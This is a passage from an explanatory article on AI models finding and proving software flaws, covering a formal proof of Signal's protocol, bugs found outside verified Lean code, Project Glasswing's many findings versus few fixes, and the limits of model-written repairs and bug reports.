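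The work took four weeks, and human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). To check that the method could tell good code from bad, the team put two old bugs back into the library, and the agents proved that both altered versions were insecure. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* quotes the team's main lesson, that once proofs are easy to produce, "the hard question is what to prove". The team spent most of its effort on specifications. The article adds that such a proof probably would not expose code elsewhere in the app that secretly copied messages.

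Software beneath a verified program can also be faulty. *Who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) describes how a researcher removed the proofs and documentation from lean-zip, a verified file-compression program, and had Claude search the remaining code for bugs without knowing that it had been verified. The verified code produced no memory errors in 105 million runs, according to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). The search found two bugs outside the code the proofs cover, one of them in the runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. This is a very good result for the proofs, but the runtime bug would still have affected users. Greg Otto of CyberScoop reports that Apple, after work on its own cryptographic library, similarly concluded that the strongest assurance comes from combining formal verification with conventional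 methods.

### More flaws found than fixed

Finding a flaw in code protects users only once someone fixes it. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, reports that CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, had gained 93,450 entries in 2026 by 9 November. Clubic reported later that month that the year's total had passed 100,000, more than twice the figure for 2025, and that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

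Only 442 of those entries credit Anthropic, but its public record of Project Glasswing shows in unusual detail what happens after a model finds a flaw.

| | 8 September | 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 | +15 |

VulnCheck's author, Patrick Garrity, calls this a staggering failure. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because Anthropic's (2026) record counts every suspected flaw as a finding before anyone has checked it, and maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. It is fairer to count only the flaws that Anthropic had reported. By Infosecurity Magazine's figures, there were roughly 5,080 distinct ones, of which maintainers had fixed about 4%. Many of those entries had appeared since September, so some maintainers had had little time to fix them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also points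 out that the record leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own software when they use Mythos on it.

Even with these corrections, the gap is large. Anthropic said in May that flaws had become easier to find than to fix and that maintainers were a major bottleneck (Help Net Security, *Anthropic*, 2026). A maintainer has to confirm the flaw, find its cause, change the code without breaking programs that depend on it, and release a new version. Users then have to install it.

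A model's suggested repair may not save much of this work. In a study by Maaz's group, Claude found that a function in the numerical library NumPy sometimes returned negative numbers when it should return only positive ones. Claude's proposed fix was wrong, and the researchers traced the error to an unstable calculation and wrote a better one. Newer agents repair flaws far more often, but every repair is another change that needs checking. Attackers can also use similar models to look for the same flaws.

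### Which checks need no understanding

Even if the critics are right that language models never understand what they write, tests and proof checkers will work as well as they do now, because their results don't depend on how the code was produced. So will human review, as long as the reviewers have enough time. A proof that no input under 64 megabytes can crash a program is equally valid whether its writer understood it or found it by trial and error.

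Review by a second model depends more on what the model can do, but not on whether that ability is called understanding. Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 bugs. It did worse on the bugs that no model recalled, so a team has more reason to worry about whether that rate will hold on unfamiliar software than about whether the model understands code.

Models are least dependable when they have to infer what a program is for. Claude's testing agent reported a bug in the Python package dateutil because a function that calculates the date of Easter sometimes gave a day that was not a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can also use the older Julian calendar. Maaz and colleagues concluded that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which rule to test.

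A more intelligent agent would reduce this work but not end it. It might find the Tuesday-to-Saturday week in the company's contracts, or ask about it before writing any code. It could also draft the specification and point out cases the manager had forgotten. But people at the company would still have to decide whether the draft matches what they want, which flaws are worth delaying a release for, and how much risk their customers should bear. They can't decide all of this in advance because, as Metz notes in *Cyber Defence*, designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program. For example, if the warehouse starts opening on Mondays, someone has to decide whether Monday now counts towards a customer's 30 days.
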